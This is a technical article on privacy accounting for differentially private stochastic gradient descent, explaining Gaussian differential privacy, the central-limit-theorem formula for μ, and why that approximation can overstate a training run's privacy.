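# The Gaussian approximation of privacy loss in DP-SGD and when it overstates privacy

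## How the privacy of DP-SGD is measured

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can reveal about any one person whose data went into it. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006 for published statistics. Trained neural networks can also reveal parts of their training data, and the standard remedy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). During training, DP-SGD limits how much any single example can change the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

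The noise lowers accuracy. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It reached 98.3% accuracy without privacy, and 97%, 95% and 90% as they tightened the privacy parameter ε from 8 to 2 to 0.5. Practitioners therefore want to add as little noise as their privacy target permits, so they have to calculate how private a given amount of noise makes the finished model. They call this calculation privacy accounting, and a method or program that performs it an accountant.

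### One step of training

Training starts from random weights and repeats the same step T times:

1. Every example in the dataset enters the batch with probability p, independently of all the others. This is Poisson sampling, and under it the size of the batch varies from step to step.
2. The program computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. It shrinks any gradient longer than a clipping bound C to length C and leaves shorter ones alone.
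3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction.

The noise multiplier σ is the size of the noise relative to C, the most that one example can contribute. The noise grows in proportion to C, so C drops out of the privacy calculation, leaving p, σ and T. In the MNIST runs the expected batch size was 600 images, so p was 0.01 and 100 steps made up one epoch, or one pass through the data on average.

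### What the attacker sees

The usual analysis assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) lists the architecture, the loss function, the initial weights and the whole dataset, except whether one example is in it. Abadi and colleagues go further and let the attacker control some or all of the other training data, which can happen when the data is crowdsourced. Most important for the mathematics, the attacker sees every intermediate model. Subtracting one model from the next recovers the noisy gradient of that update, so only the noise added in step 3 hides the example.

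This is realistic in some settings, such as federated training, where many devices send updates to a server and an eavesdropper sees these noisy gradients, as *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) points out. More often, an outsider gets only the final model. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues studied that case in *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) by attacking models. For a language model fine-tuned with batches of 2,048, the standard analysis gave ε = 8, while their attacks demonstrated only ε = 2.1.

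That gap is not a reliable safety margin, because a stronger attack might narrow it. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, showed that no general margin exists. He built a loss function that writes the record of all earlier steps into the weights, so the final model alone leaks exactly as much as the full sequence. Better bounds for the final model need restrictions on the loss, such as convexity, which deep networks do not meet. The attacker who sees everything therefore remains the standard, and the "true" ε of a training run means the ε against that attacker.

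### The guarantee

Two datasets are neighbours if one of them contains a single example that the other lacks and they agree on everything else. A randomized algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With δ = 0, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so seemingly small errors in ε matter.

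The allowance δ covers outcomes for which the factor fails, and it has to be small. A program that publishes each person's raw record with probability δ and does nothing else satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because removing one person changes the output only with probability δ. On N people, it exposes Nδ records on average. With δ = 1/N, that is one record per run, so practitioners choose a δ well below 1/N. Typical values lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷.

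A private algorithm satisfies differential privacy for many (ε, δ) pairs. A smaller ε requires a larger δ, and the curve δ(ε) is the algorithm's privacy profile. In *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) computed four points on this curve for a run with T = 10,000, p = 0.001 and σ = 0.8. They did the same for a variant that draws a fixed-size batch at each step.

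| δ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with fixed-size batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 10.62 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 12.98 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 15.26 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 17.48 |

The right-hand column shows why the first step of the algorithm, sampling the batch, matters. When the batch size is fixed, adding one example to the batch means removing another, so the sum can change by up to 2C instead of C. Matching the Poisson guarantee then takes twice the noise. Much software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, as Abadi and colleagues did for efficiency, but calculates the privacy loss as if it had used Poisson sampling. This error is separate from that of the Gaussian approximation, and everything below assumes Poisson sampling.

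### The privacy loss

Suppose the attacker holds an output ω and wants to know whether a particular example was in the training data. Write Q(ω) for the probability density of that output with the example and P(ω) for its density without. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio,

Y = log(Q(ω)/P(ω)), with ω drawn from Q.

The privacy loss is random because the output is random. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, interprets it as the strength of the attacker's evidence. A positive loss supports the true hypothesis, a very large one makes the attacker nearly certain of it, and a negative loss supports the false hypothesis. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, an attacker's best test is to compare the likelihood ratio with a threshold.

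The privacy profile follows from the distribution of Y alone. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value that Q(S) − e^ε P(S) can take over all sets S. The best S contains exactly the outputs whose loss exceeds ε, since each of these adds something positive and any other output adds nothing or subtracts. On that set P(ω) equals e^{−Y} Q(ω), so

δ(ε) = E[(1 − e^{ε−Y})₊],

where the subscript plus sign replaces negative values by zero. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, prove the formula and build their accountant on it.

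Losses below ε contribute nothing to this expectation. The probability of a loss above ε is multiplied by a weight that grows with the excess, about 0.1 for a loss 0.1 above ε and 0.95 for a loss 3 above. So δ measures the upper tail of the privacy loss, and when δ is 10⁻⁶, ε depends on outcomes that occur about once in a million runs. An approximation can therefore fit the bulk of the distribution closely and still get ε wrong.

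### Adding up the steps

The densities of two independent outputs multiply, so the logarithms of their ratios add. The privacy loss of a whole run is therefore the sum of the losses of its steps.

The steps of DP-SGD are not independent, because each gradient depends on the model that the earlier steps produced. The argument still holds if one pair of distributions, called a dominating pair, is at least as easy to tell apart as the two possible outputs of any step, whatever happened in earlier steps. Lebeda and colleagues, following earlier work, use the theorem that if a pair dominates one step, then T independent draws from each distribution dominate T steps.

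For DP-SGD such a pair exists and is simple. Divide everything by C, so that the noise has standard deviation σ and the example's clipped gradient has length at most 1. The worst case is a gradient of length exactly 1 that points in the same direction at every step, with the other examples contributing nothing that could hide it. Noise in all other directions looks the same with and without the example, so it carries no evidence, and one dimension is left. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) carries out this reduction in detail. Without the example, the attacker sees a draw from

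N(0, σ²).

With the example, the batch includes it with probability p and the mean shifts to 1; otherwise nothing changes. The attacker sees a draw from

(1 − p) N(0, σ²) + p N(1, σ²).

These are P and Q for a single step. For the full run, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives the T-fold products of P and Q as the worst case. The bound is exact because some datasets and gradients attain it.

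Dividing the two densities at an observed value x gives the loss of one step:

Y = log(1 − p + p·e^{(2x−1)/(2σ²)}).

If p = 1, every example takes part in every step, and the logarithm and the exponential cancel. The loss is then linear in x and exactly normal, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². A sum of T such losses is also normal, and the privacy profile has a closed form. With sampling (p < 1), the loss is no longer normal, because it can never fall below log(1 − p) but has no upper limit. In the run from the table, the lowest possible loss in a step is −0.001, whereas x = 4 produces a loss of 0.21. The total loss is the sum of T of these skewed terms, and accounting for DP-SGD means finding the upper tail of that sum.

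Since neighbours can differ by adding an example or by removing one, the definition has to hold with the two distributions in either order. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) treats the two orders separately and takes the larger δ at each ε. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that for Gaussian noise the order given above, in which the output comes from the mixture, is always the worse one. They searched a wide range of settings and found no counterexample. For Laplace noise, which is more sharply peaked, the same claim can fail after only two steps.

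### Three kinds of accountant

The oldest approach is to find an (ε, δ) pair for each step and combine the pairs with a general theorem. It wastes a lot, because a single pair is a poor summary of a whole profile. Abadi and colleagues replaced it with the moments accountant, which later work absorbed into a framework named Rényi differential privacy. A Rényi accountant tracks the quantity

α(λ) = log E[e^{λY}]

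for a range of positive λ. Exponentials of independent sums multiply, so α(λ) for the run is just T times its value for one step, which a computer finds by numerical integration. The conversion back to a guarantee uses the fact that (1 − e^{ε−Y})₊ never exceeds e^{λ(Y−ε)}. Taking expectations on both sides gives

δ(ε) ≤ e^{α(λ) − λε},

and the accountant picks the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. For p = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 epochs, the method gave Abadi and colleagues ε = 1.26 where the best general theorem gave 9.34. At 400 epochs the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. The result is still higher than the truth, since the inequality is loose for most values of Y.

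A Gaussian accountant uses the central limit theorem to approximate the sum of T privacy losses as normal, then calculates the privacy level from a single closed formula. This approach is based on Gaussian differential privacy, which measures privacy by how hard it is to tell two normal distributions apart. A numerical accountant instead computes the distribution of the sum on a fine grid and returns upper and lower bounds on ε.

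The accuracy of the ε calculation affects how long a model can be trained. Gopi and colleagues estimate that lowering the computed ε from 2 to 1 through better analysis can allow four times as many epochs within the same privacy budget. Overestimating ε wastes some of that budget, while underestimating it means the model leaks more than its owner promised, and nothing in the training run reveals the error.

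A Rényi accountant cannot return an ε that is too small, because its one inequality always errs towards a larger δ. A numerical accountant's upper bound is also safe, apart from floating-point rounding at extremely small δ. The Gaussian approximation, however, can return an ε that is too small. Steinke notes that converting the general error bound for the central limit theorem into a privacy guarantee adds a term of order 1/√T to δ. For 10,000 steps, that term is around 0.01, a thousand times larger than a δ of 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore too weak to rule out an error in either direction, and when Gopi and colleagues ran the Gaussian accountant on DP-SGD, it returned an ε well below the true one.

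## Gaussian differential privacy as a definition

The privacy loss measures the strength of the attacker's evidence. The attacker's error rates give the same information more concretely. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy in terms of these error rates, and the Gaussian accountant's results use that definition.

### The attacker's test

The attacker has to decide whether the output came from P, without the person's example, or from Q, with it. A decision rule can go wrong by reporting someone who was absent, a false positive, or by missing someone who was present, a false negative. One error rate alone means little, since an attacker who always answers "present" has no false negatives at all. What matters is the lowest false negative rate β that any test can reach at each false positive rate α. This is the trade-off function of P and Q:

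T(P, Q)(α) = the lowest β among all tests whose false positive rate is at most α.

If P and Q are identical, the output is useless to the attacker, who can only answer "present" at random with probability α, giving a false negative rate of 1 − α. Dong and colleagues call this function Id, which represents perfect privacy. All other trade-off functions lie on or below it, and the lower they lie, the easier the attack.

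An algorithm M is f-differentially private (f-DP) if T(M(D), M(D′)) ≥ f at every α, for all neighbours D and D′. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^{−ε}(1 − δ − α)},

whose graph consists of straight lines.

A single (ε, δ) pair can badly understate an algorithm's privacy protection. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych considers an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise to a statistic and satisfies ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best attack on it has error rates of about 40% each, whereas that pair alone would allow an attack with both rates at about 12%. The algorithm satisfies every (ε, δ) pair in its privacy profile at once, and the other pairs rule out attacks that this one allows.

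The trade-off function f and the full profile δ(ε) contain the same information, so each can be computed from the other. A test that returns "present" on a set S of outputs has α = P(S) and β = 1 − Q(S). Since δ(ε) is the largest value of Q(S) − e^ε P(S) over all S, it is also the largest value of 1 − f(α) − e^ε α over all α.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the attacker receives one number x from either N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1) and has to say which distribution produced it. Larger values of x favour the second, so the best test answers "present" when x exceeds some threshold t. Its false positive rate is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and its false negative rate is Φ(t − μ). Solving the first expression for t and substituting it into the second gives

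G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP) if it is f-DP with f = G_μ. Determining whether someone's data was used is then at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with one draw. In a DP-SGD step without sampling, the attacker compares N(0, σ²) with N(1, σ²). Dividing by σ gives the standard test with μ = 1/σ, so G_{1/σ} describes the step's privacy exactly.

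Some algorithms do not satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. One example is a program that publishes each person's raw record with probability δ. An attacker who answers "present" only on seeing a person's record detects a fraction δ of the people who are present, with no false positives. Under μ-GDP, an attacker with no false positives can detect no one, because G_μ(0) = 1.

The conversion to (ε, δ) follows from the privacy loss, which for this test is μx − μ²/2. Its variance is μ², and its mean is μ²/2 when x comes from N(μ, 1) and −μ²/2 when x comes from N(0, 1). The probabilities that it exceeds ε in these two cases give

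δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This formula gives the whole privacy profile of a Gaussian test in terms of one parameter, μ. The table shows what three values of μ mean. Its attack rates come from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), which rounds the three values of ε to 2, 4 and 10.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 10% false positives |
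|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 21.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 38.9% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 37.2% | 76.4% |

Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They call μ = 3 basically non-private. At that level, an attacker can keep both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to 7%.

Unlike ε, μ does not depend on a choice of δ. Gomez and colleagues give μ = 1.26 for Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹, and μ = 1.31 for Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first algorithm is therefore slightly more private, even though its ε is larger.

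### Composition

Dong and colleagues define the product f ⊗ g of two trade-off functions f = T(P, Q) and g = T(P′, Q′) as the trade-off function for an attacker who sees an independent output from each pair. They prove that if the algorithms in a sequence are f₁-DP, …, f_T-DP, their composition is (f₁ ⊗ … ⊗ f_T)-DP, even when each algorithm depends on the outputs of the earlier ones. In general this bound cannot be improved.

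For Gaussian trade-off functions the product is easy to work out. After T steps the attacker holds T numbers with independent standard normal noise, and the person's presence shifts the means from (0, …, 0) to (μ₁, …, μ_T). The noise looks the same in every direction, so only the distance between the two points matters, and

μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²).

The total is again exactly Gaussian. DP-SGD with p = 1 has μ_t = 1/σ at each step, so the full run is exactly (√T/σ)-GDP for any number of steps T. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) applies the same rule outside training, to diffusion models, which generate data in many steps that each add Gaussian noise.

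Without sampling, though, a run of 10,000 steps needs σ = 100 to reach μ = 1. The run with σ = 0.8 and p = 0.001 in the earlier table had ε = 0.80 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Without sampling, the same noise would give μ = 125, which is practically no protection.

### What sampling does to the trade-off function

Take any test with false positive rate α and apply it to one step with sampling. With probability 1 − p the batch leaves the person out. The output then looks just as it would if the person were absent, and the test misses them with probability 1 − α. With probability p the batch includes the person, and the test misses them with probability at least f(α), where f is the trade-off function of the step without sampling. The trade-off function with sampling is therefore

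f_p = p f + (1 − p) Id.

Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove this for Poisson sampling, where the rest of the batch is also random. For σ = 1 and p = 0.01, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives catches 9.2% of members in one step without sampling and 1.08% with it, barely more than the 1% they would catch by guessing.

This covers only one order of the two datasets. Swapping them exchanges the two errors, which reflects the curve in the diagonal and gives the inverse function f_p⁻¹. The guarantee has to hold in both orders, so Bu and colleagues take the smaller of f_p and f_p⁻¹ at each α. This minimum may not be convex, but a trade-off function always is, because an attacker can choose between two tests at random. Bu and colleagues therefore replace the minimum with the largest convex function that lies below it.

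For a full run, they multiply f_p by itself T times and then symmetrise the product in this way, which gives a valid bound for any finite T. Dong and colleagues analysed fixed-size batches, with neighbours that differ by replacing one record. They symmetrise each step before composing and get a different bound.

The mixture f_p is no longer Gaussian. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give a short proof for p = 1/2 and σ = 1. The best test again compares x with a threshold t, and its false negative rate is ½Φ(t) + ½Φ(t − 1). If the trade-off function were G_μ for some μ, this would equal Φ(t − μ) for every t. Differentiating both sides and dividing by the standard normal density at t gives

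½ + ½e^{t − 1/2} = e^{μt − μ²/2}.

As t goes to minus infinity, the left side approaches ½ and the right side approaches 0, so no μ works.

For a general p, the left side approaches 1 − p, which matches the lower limit of log(1 − p) on the privacy loss of one step. After T steps the limit is T log(1 − p), which is about −10 for 10,000 steps at p = 0.001. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so the total loss is not exactly normal after any finite number of steps.

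Symmetrising the trade-off function does not make it Gaussian either. For one step with σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the symmetrised function is a straight line between α = 0.31 and α = 0.69, whereas G_μ is curved everywhere.

The composition rule for μ does not apply with sampling. The run has an exact trade-off function, but no simple formula for it is known. In 2019 Dong and colleagues considered the function cumbersome to compute numerically, so they used a central limit theorem to find a G_μ close to it.

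### The guarantee and the estimate

A μ-GDP guarantee applies to one algorithm with a fixed number of steps, and it holds if and only if the algorithm's trade-off function is at least G_μ at every α. The central limit theorem concerns a sequence of ever longer runs whose trade-off functions approach some G_μ. Putting the parameters of an actual run into the limit gives a curve close to the run's trade-off function, but the curve may lie above or below it. Where the curve lies above, it overstates the run's privacy.

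Gomez and colleagues recall that it was unclear whether the Gaussian curve for DP-SGD understated or overstated privacy until a comparison by Gopi and colleagues showed that it overstated privacy.

Bu and colleagues wrote that DP-SGD is "approximately" or "asymptotically" Gaussian differentially private. Some later work has dropped the qualifier. *DP-GENG* (2025), which condenses a private dataset into a small synthetic one, quotes the limit as T goes to infinity, then states that a finite run satisfies it and solves the formula for the noise.

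The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) makes a different mistake, claiming that sampling turns μ into pμ. With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, that would make one step 0.01-GDP. An attacker with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could then identify at most 1.04 of every 10,000 members. By the formula for f_p, the best attack at that rate identifies 1.32. Guessing would identify 1, so the attack's gain over guessing is about eight times what the claimed guarantee allows.

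The assumption also affects audits, which attack trained models to measure how much they leak. An audit measures a few pairs of error rates. If the true trade-off function is Gaussian, one pair determines the rest of the curve, and several audits have relied on this. Modi and colleagues treat the inference as a heuristic and also report a weaker estimate that does not need it.

They point out that hiding the intermediate models can break the Gaussian shape even without sampling. In their example, a first step draws a random number and keeps it secret, and a second step uses the person's data only if that number is positive. The final output then follows the same half-and-half mixture as in their proof.

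GDP itself is not an approximation. As *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) correctly states, it is exact for sequences of Gaussian mechanisms, while for other algorithms the central limit theorem gives an approximate μ.

When Gomez and colleagues proposed μ as the standard way to report privacy, they often met the belief that GDP is only an asymptotic notion. They call this a misconception and trace it to the early papers' focus on limits. They use a numerical accountant to find their own μ, which is the smallest value for which G_μ stays on or below the computed trade-off function. This μ holds for the run at hand, however few steps it has.

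One example is an image classifier trained with σ = 9.4, p ≈ 0.33 and T = 2,000. Sampling never makes a step less private, so μ = √T/σ = 4.76 is valid for this run. At a 10% false positive rate, that guarantee would let an attacker identify more than 99.9% of members. The smallest valid μ is 1.57, which limits the attacker to 61%.

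## The central limit theorem and the formula it gives for DP-SGD

The privacy loss of a training run is a sum of T random terms, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. If the total loss were exactly normal, with a mean equal to half its variance, the run's trade-off function would be G_μ, and μ alone would describe its privacy. The formula for DP-SGD comes from making this idea precise.

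### The limit theorem

*Privacy Loss Classes* (Sommer, Meiser and Mohammadi, 2019) gave the first central limit theorem for privacy loss. It was submitted in August 2018, about nine months before *Gaussian Differential Privacy* appeared. The theorem covers a single step repeated n times. If the loss of one step has mean m, variance v and a finite third absolute moment, the total loss has mean nm and variance nv, and its distribution approaches a normal one with an error of at most order 1/√n.

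Some algorithms can produce outputs that are possible only if the person is in the data. The loss for such an output is infinite, which no normal distribution can represent. Sommer and colleagues therefore track the probability of these outputs separately. If one step produces such an output with probability q, then n steps produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. DP-SGD has no such outputs, because Gaussian noise can turn any value into any other.

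If the same step is repeated n times, the mean of the total privacy loss grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows only like √n. The attacker becomes certain as n goes to infinity, so the limit is not useful for measuring privacy. Dong and colleagues avoid this by considering a separate run of n steps for each n, with more private steps in longer runs. A step in the run of length 10,000 may reveal much less than a step in the run of length 100. They also let each step depend on the outputs of the earlier ones.

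Their theorem concerns symmetric trade-off functions, which stay the same when the two datasets change places. It has four conditions on the privacy losses of the n steps, as n goes to infinity:

1. The means add up to a total that approaches some number K.
2. The largest single mean approaches 0.
3. The second moments (the averages of the squared losses) add up to a total that approaches some positive number s².
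4. The third absolute moments add up to a total that approaches 0.

Under these conditions, the trade-off function of the whole run approaches G_μ with μ = 2K/s, and the largest gap between the two curves over all false positive rates shrinks to 0.

The total loss averages K with the person's example in the data and −K without it. Since each step's mean loss is tiny, s is the standard deviation of the total. The attacker thus has to tell apart two normal distributions whose centres are 2K/s standard deviations apart. The condition on third moments rules out runs in which a few rare steps supply much of the evidence.

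In an example with 10 steps, each step satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 1/√10, about 0.32. The theorem gives G₁ as the approximate trade-off function for the 10 steps combined. Dong and colleagues found that the exact function differs from G₁ by less than 0.013 at every α.

In every case they worked out, s² equaled 2K, so μ is s. They left open whether this always holds, but there is a quick reason to expect it. When the run excludes the person's example, e raised to the loss is a ratio of two densities, and its average is 1. If the loss is normal with mean −K and variance s², that average is e^{−K + s²/2}, which equals 1 only when s² = 2K. This is not a proof, because the averages of a sequence of runs need not approach the average of their limit. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) proved the equality.

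The same paper also describes limits that are not Gaussian. In general, the limiting loss has an infinitely divisible distribution, meaning that for any n it can be written as the sum of n independent, identically distributed parts. Normal distributions have this property, but so do Poisson distributions, which describe counts of rare events. Dong and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which each step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a tiny δ, and the δs add up to a total Δ that does not vanish. In the limit, the attacker faces a Gaussian test but also has a separate chance of 1 − e^{−Δ} of seeing an output that gives the answer away.

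### Deriving the formula

One step of DP-SGD compares the density of (1 − p) N(0, σ²) + p N(1, σ²) with that of N(0, σ²). At an observed value x, their ratio is

1 + p(W − 1), where W = e^{(2x−1)/(2σ²)}.

W is the likelihood ratio for a step that certainly includes the person, and sampling pulls it towards 1. Suppose the person is absent, so that x comes from N(0, σ²). Then log W is normal with mean −1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ², which makes W lognormal. The mean of a lognormal variable is e^{mean + variance/2} of its logarithm, so

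E[W] = e^{−1/(2σ²) + 1/(2σ²)} = 1.

Squaring W doubles the logarithm, which doubles its mean and quadruples its variance. Hence

E[W²] = e^{−1/σ² + 2/σ²} = e^{1/σ²},

and the variance of W is e^{1/σ²} − 1. Call this number v. Statisticians know it as the χ²-divergence between the two normal distributions.

The privacy loss of the step is Y = log(1 + u), with u = p(W − 1). If u is small, Y is close to u − u²/2. The average of u is 0 and the average of u² is p²v, so without the example the loss has

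mean −p²v/2 and variance p²v,

up to terms of order p³. With the example present, each value of x becomes 1 + u times as likely. The average of (1 + u)(u − u²/2) is +p²v/2 to the same accuracy, and the variance does not change at this order.

Over T steps the means and variances add up. The total loss has variance Tp²v, and its mean is plus or minus half of that. These are exactly the mean and variance of the loss in the test between N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1) if μ² = Tp²v. Therefore

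μ = p√(T(e^{1/σ²} − 1)).

As T goes to infinity and p shrinks so that p√T approaches a constant ν, the variance approaches ν²v. The third absolute moments add up to about Tp³ E|W − 1|³, which is ν³ E|W − 1|³/√T and goes to 0. The conditions of the theorem therefore hold, and the trade-off function of the run approaches G_μ with μ = ν√(e^{1/σ²} − 1).

Bu and colleagues had to extend the theorem to reach this result, since sampling makes the trade-off function of one step asymmetric. Their version puts the conditions on the privacy losses under both datasets. It also covers other kinds of noise. If the step without sampling has trade-off function f, the limit is μ = ν√χ²(f), where χ²(f) is the χ²-divergence between the two distributions that define f. This requires W to have a finite fourth moment, which holds for Gaussian noise at any σ. Optimizers that compute their updates from the noisy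 gradients, such as Adam and AdaGrad, have the same μ as plain DP-SGD, because processing a noisy gradient further reveals nothing new about the data.

For the earlier run with T = 10,000, p = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, v is 3.77. The privacy loss of one step has a standard deviation of about 0.002. Over the run, the standard deviation grows to 0.19, which is also the value of μ.

Unlike earlier accountants, the formula shows how each setting affects μ. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles μ, and halving the sampling probability halves it. For a fixed number of epochs E = pT, the formula becomes μ = √(pE(e^{1/σ²} − 1)), so halving the batch size lowers μ by a factor of √2, even though the run takes twice as many steps.

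When the noise σ is large, e^{1/σ²} − 1 is close to 1/σ², so μ is close to p√T/σ, the value given by the mistaken rule that sampling turns a step's μ into pμ. At σ = 4 the formula and the rule differ by less than 2%. At σ = 1 the formula gives 1.31p√T and the rule gives p√T, and at σ = 0.5 the formula gives 7.3p√T and the rule gives 2p√T.

### A different constant for fixed-size batches

Dong and colleagues had derived an earlier formula of this type for batches of a fixed size. Since replacing a record can move the sum by up to 2C, they measure the noise against 2C. If s is the standard deviation of the noise divided by 2C, and p is the batch size divided by the size of the dataset, their limit is

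μ = p√T · √(2(e^{1/s²} Φ(1.5/s) + 3Φ(−0.5/s) − 2)).

At s = 1 this is 1.71p√T, compared with 1.31p√T for Poisson sampling at σ = 1. The difference comes from symmetrising each step before composing. A sampled step can produce a large loss in only one direction, and symmetrising allows large losses in both, which increases the variance.

The gap is wider when the two formulas are compared at the same actual noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 2C means s = 1 in the fixed-size formula and σ = 2 in the Poisson formula. The Poisson formula then gives μ = 0.53p√T. Using it for a program that draws fixed-size batches would therefore understate μ by a factor of about three at this noise level, in addition to any error from the normal approximation.

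### What the formula assumes about a finite run

Anyone who applies the formula to an actual run assumes that the run already lies close to the limit. This amounts to several assumptions.

The number of steps T has to be large for the sum to be approximately normal. Most training runs have thousands of steps or more, so this seems the easiest condition to meet.

The sampling probability p has to be small enough that u = p(W − 1) is small and log(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2. How small depends on σ, because W can be very large when σ is small. Half of E[W²] comes from draws with x ≥ 2, whatever σ is. For σ = 1.1, x = 2 is 1.8 standard deviations from 0, and a run of 14,000 steps has about 490 such draws. For σ = 0.5, it is four standard deviations from 0, and a run of 23,400 steps has 0.74 such draws on average. About half of the variance in the formula then comes from draws that never occur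 in many runs. At x = 2, with σ = 0.5 and p = 256/60,000, u is 1.7 and the true loss is 1.0. So σ must not be small for the formula to be accurate, although the theorem holds for any fixed σ.

The product p√T has to be moderate. If p stays fixed while T grows, μ goes to infinity and there is no limit. Training for longer at the same p therefore moves away from the sequence of runs in the theorem. Dong and colleagues argue that p√T is usually small in practice. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on 1.2 million images for about 90 epochs in batches of 128, which makes p√T about 0.1.

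Finally, δ has to stay fixed while T grows. The ε from the formula then eventually comes close to the true one, but the theorem doesn't give the number of steps this takes. The smaller δ is, the further out in the tail the normal approximation has to be accurate. Practitioners choose δ below 1/N, so δ shrinks as datasets grow.

### The evidence for the formula

Sommer and colleagues ran an early test on DP-SGD with p = 0.01 and σ = 4, for up to 65,536 steps. They computed ε from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the total loss, and the result was very close to numerical upper and lower bounds. This is an easy case because the large amount of noise gives W a variance of only 0.06.

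Bu and colleagues made the fuller case by training a small network on MNIST with p = 256/60,000 and comparing the formula with the moments accountant. Both ε values in the table are for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| σ | Epochs | Test accuracy | μ from the formula | ε from the formula | ε from the moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 96.6% | 0.57 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
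| 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 97.6% | 2.00 | 9.98 | 13.27 |
| 0.55 | 68 | 97.8% | 2.76 | 14.98 | 18.72 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 |

In the first five rows, the formula gives an ε 20% to 30% lower than the moments accountant does, and in the last row 4% lower. At σ = 0.7, the difference lowers e^ε from about 1,200 to about 160. For runs on three other datasets (incomes, film reviews and film ratings) with σ between 0.55 and 0.6, the formula gave an ε around 10 and the moments accountant around 15. Because of such gaps, Bu and colleagues proposed training with less noise.

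The two methods also give different lower bounds on the attacker's errors. For the model with 96.6% accuracy, the formula implies that the false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 77.6%, while the moments accountant's ε of 3.01 guarantees only 9.4%. Most of this difference comes from comparing a whole trade-off function with a single (ε, δ) pair. The formula's own pair, ε = 2.32 at δ = 10⁻⁵, would guarantee a sum of only about 18%.

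A more basic limitation of the comparison is that the moments accountant errs only upwards, so the table doesn't show whether a lower figure from another method is more accurate or too low.

### What the theorems prove

Bu and colleagues prove two theorems that support the comparison. If p√T approaches a positive constant as T grows, then in the limit the formula gives a strictly smaller δ than the moments accountant at every ε, and the trade-off function G_μ guarantees at least as much privacy as all the moments accountant's (ε, δ) pairs combined.

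The reason lies in the inequality behind the moments accountant, which replaces (1 − e^{ε−Y})₊ by e^{λ(Y−ε)}. For any positive λ, the replacement is greater than 1 whenever the loss Y exceeds ε. Its average is therefore at least Q(Y > ε), the probability of such a loss when the example is present. The exact δ is smaller than that:

δ(ε) = Q(Y > ε) − e^ε P(Y > ε).

So the moments accountant overshoots by at least e^ε P(Y > ε) for every λ. In the limit this term equals e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2). For μ = 1.13 and ε = 5.07, the values in the third row of the table, the limiting δ is 10⁻⁵, and the moments accountant must give at least about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. In the limit it actually gives about 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times that minimum, because e^{λ(Y−ε)} is far above 1 for losses well over ε and still above 0 for losses below it.

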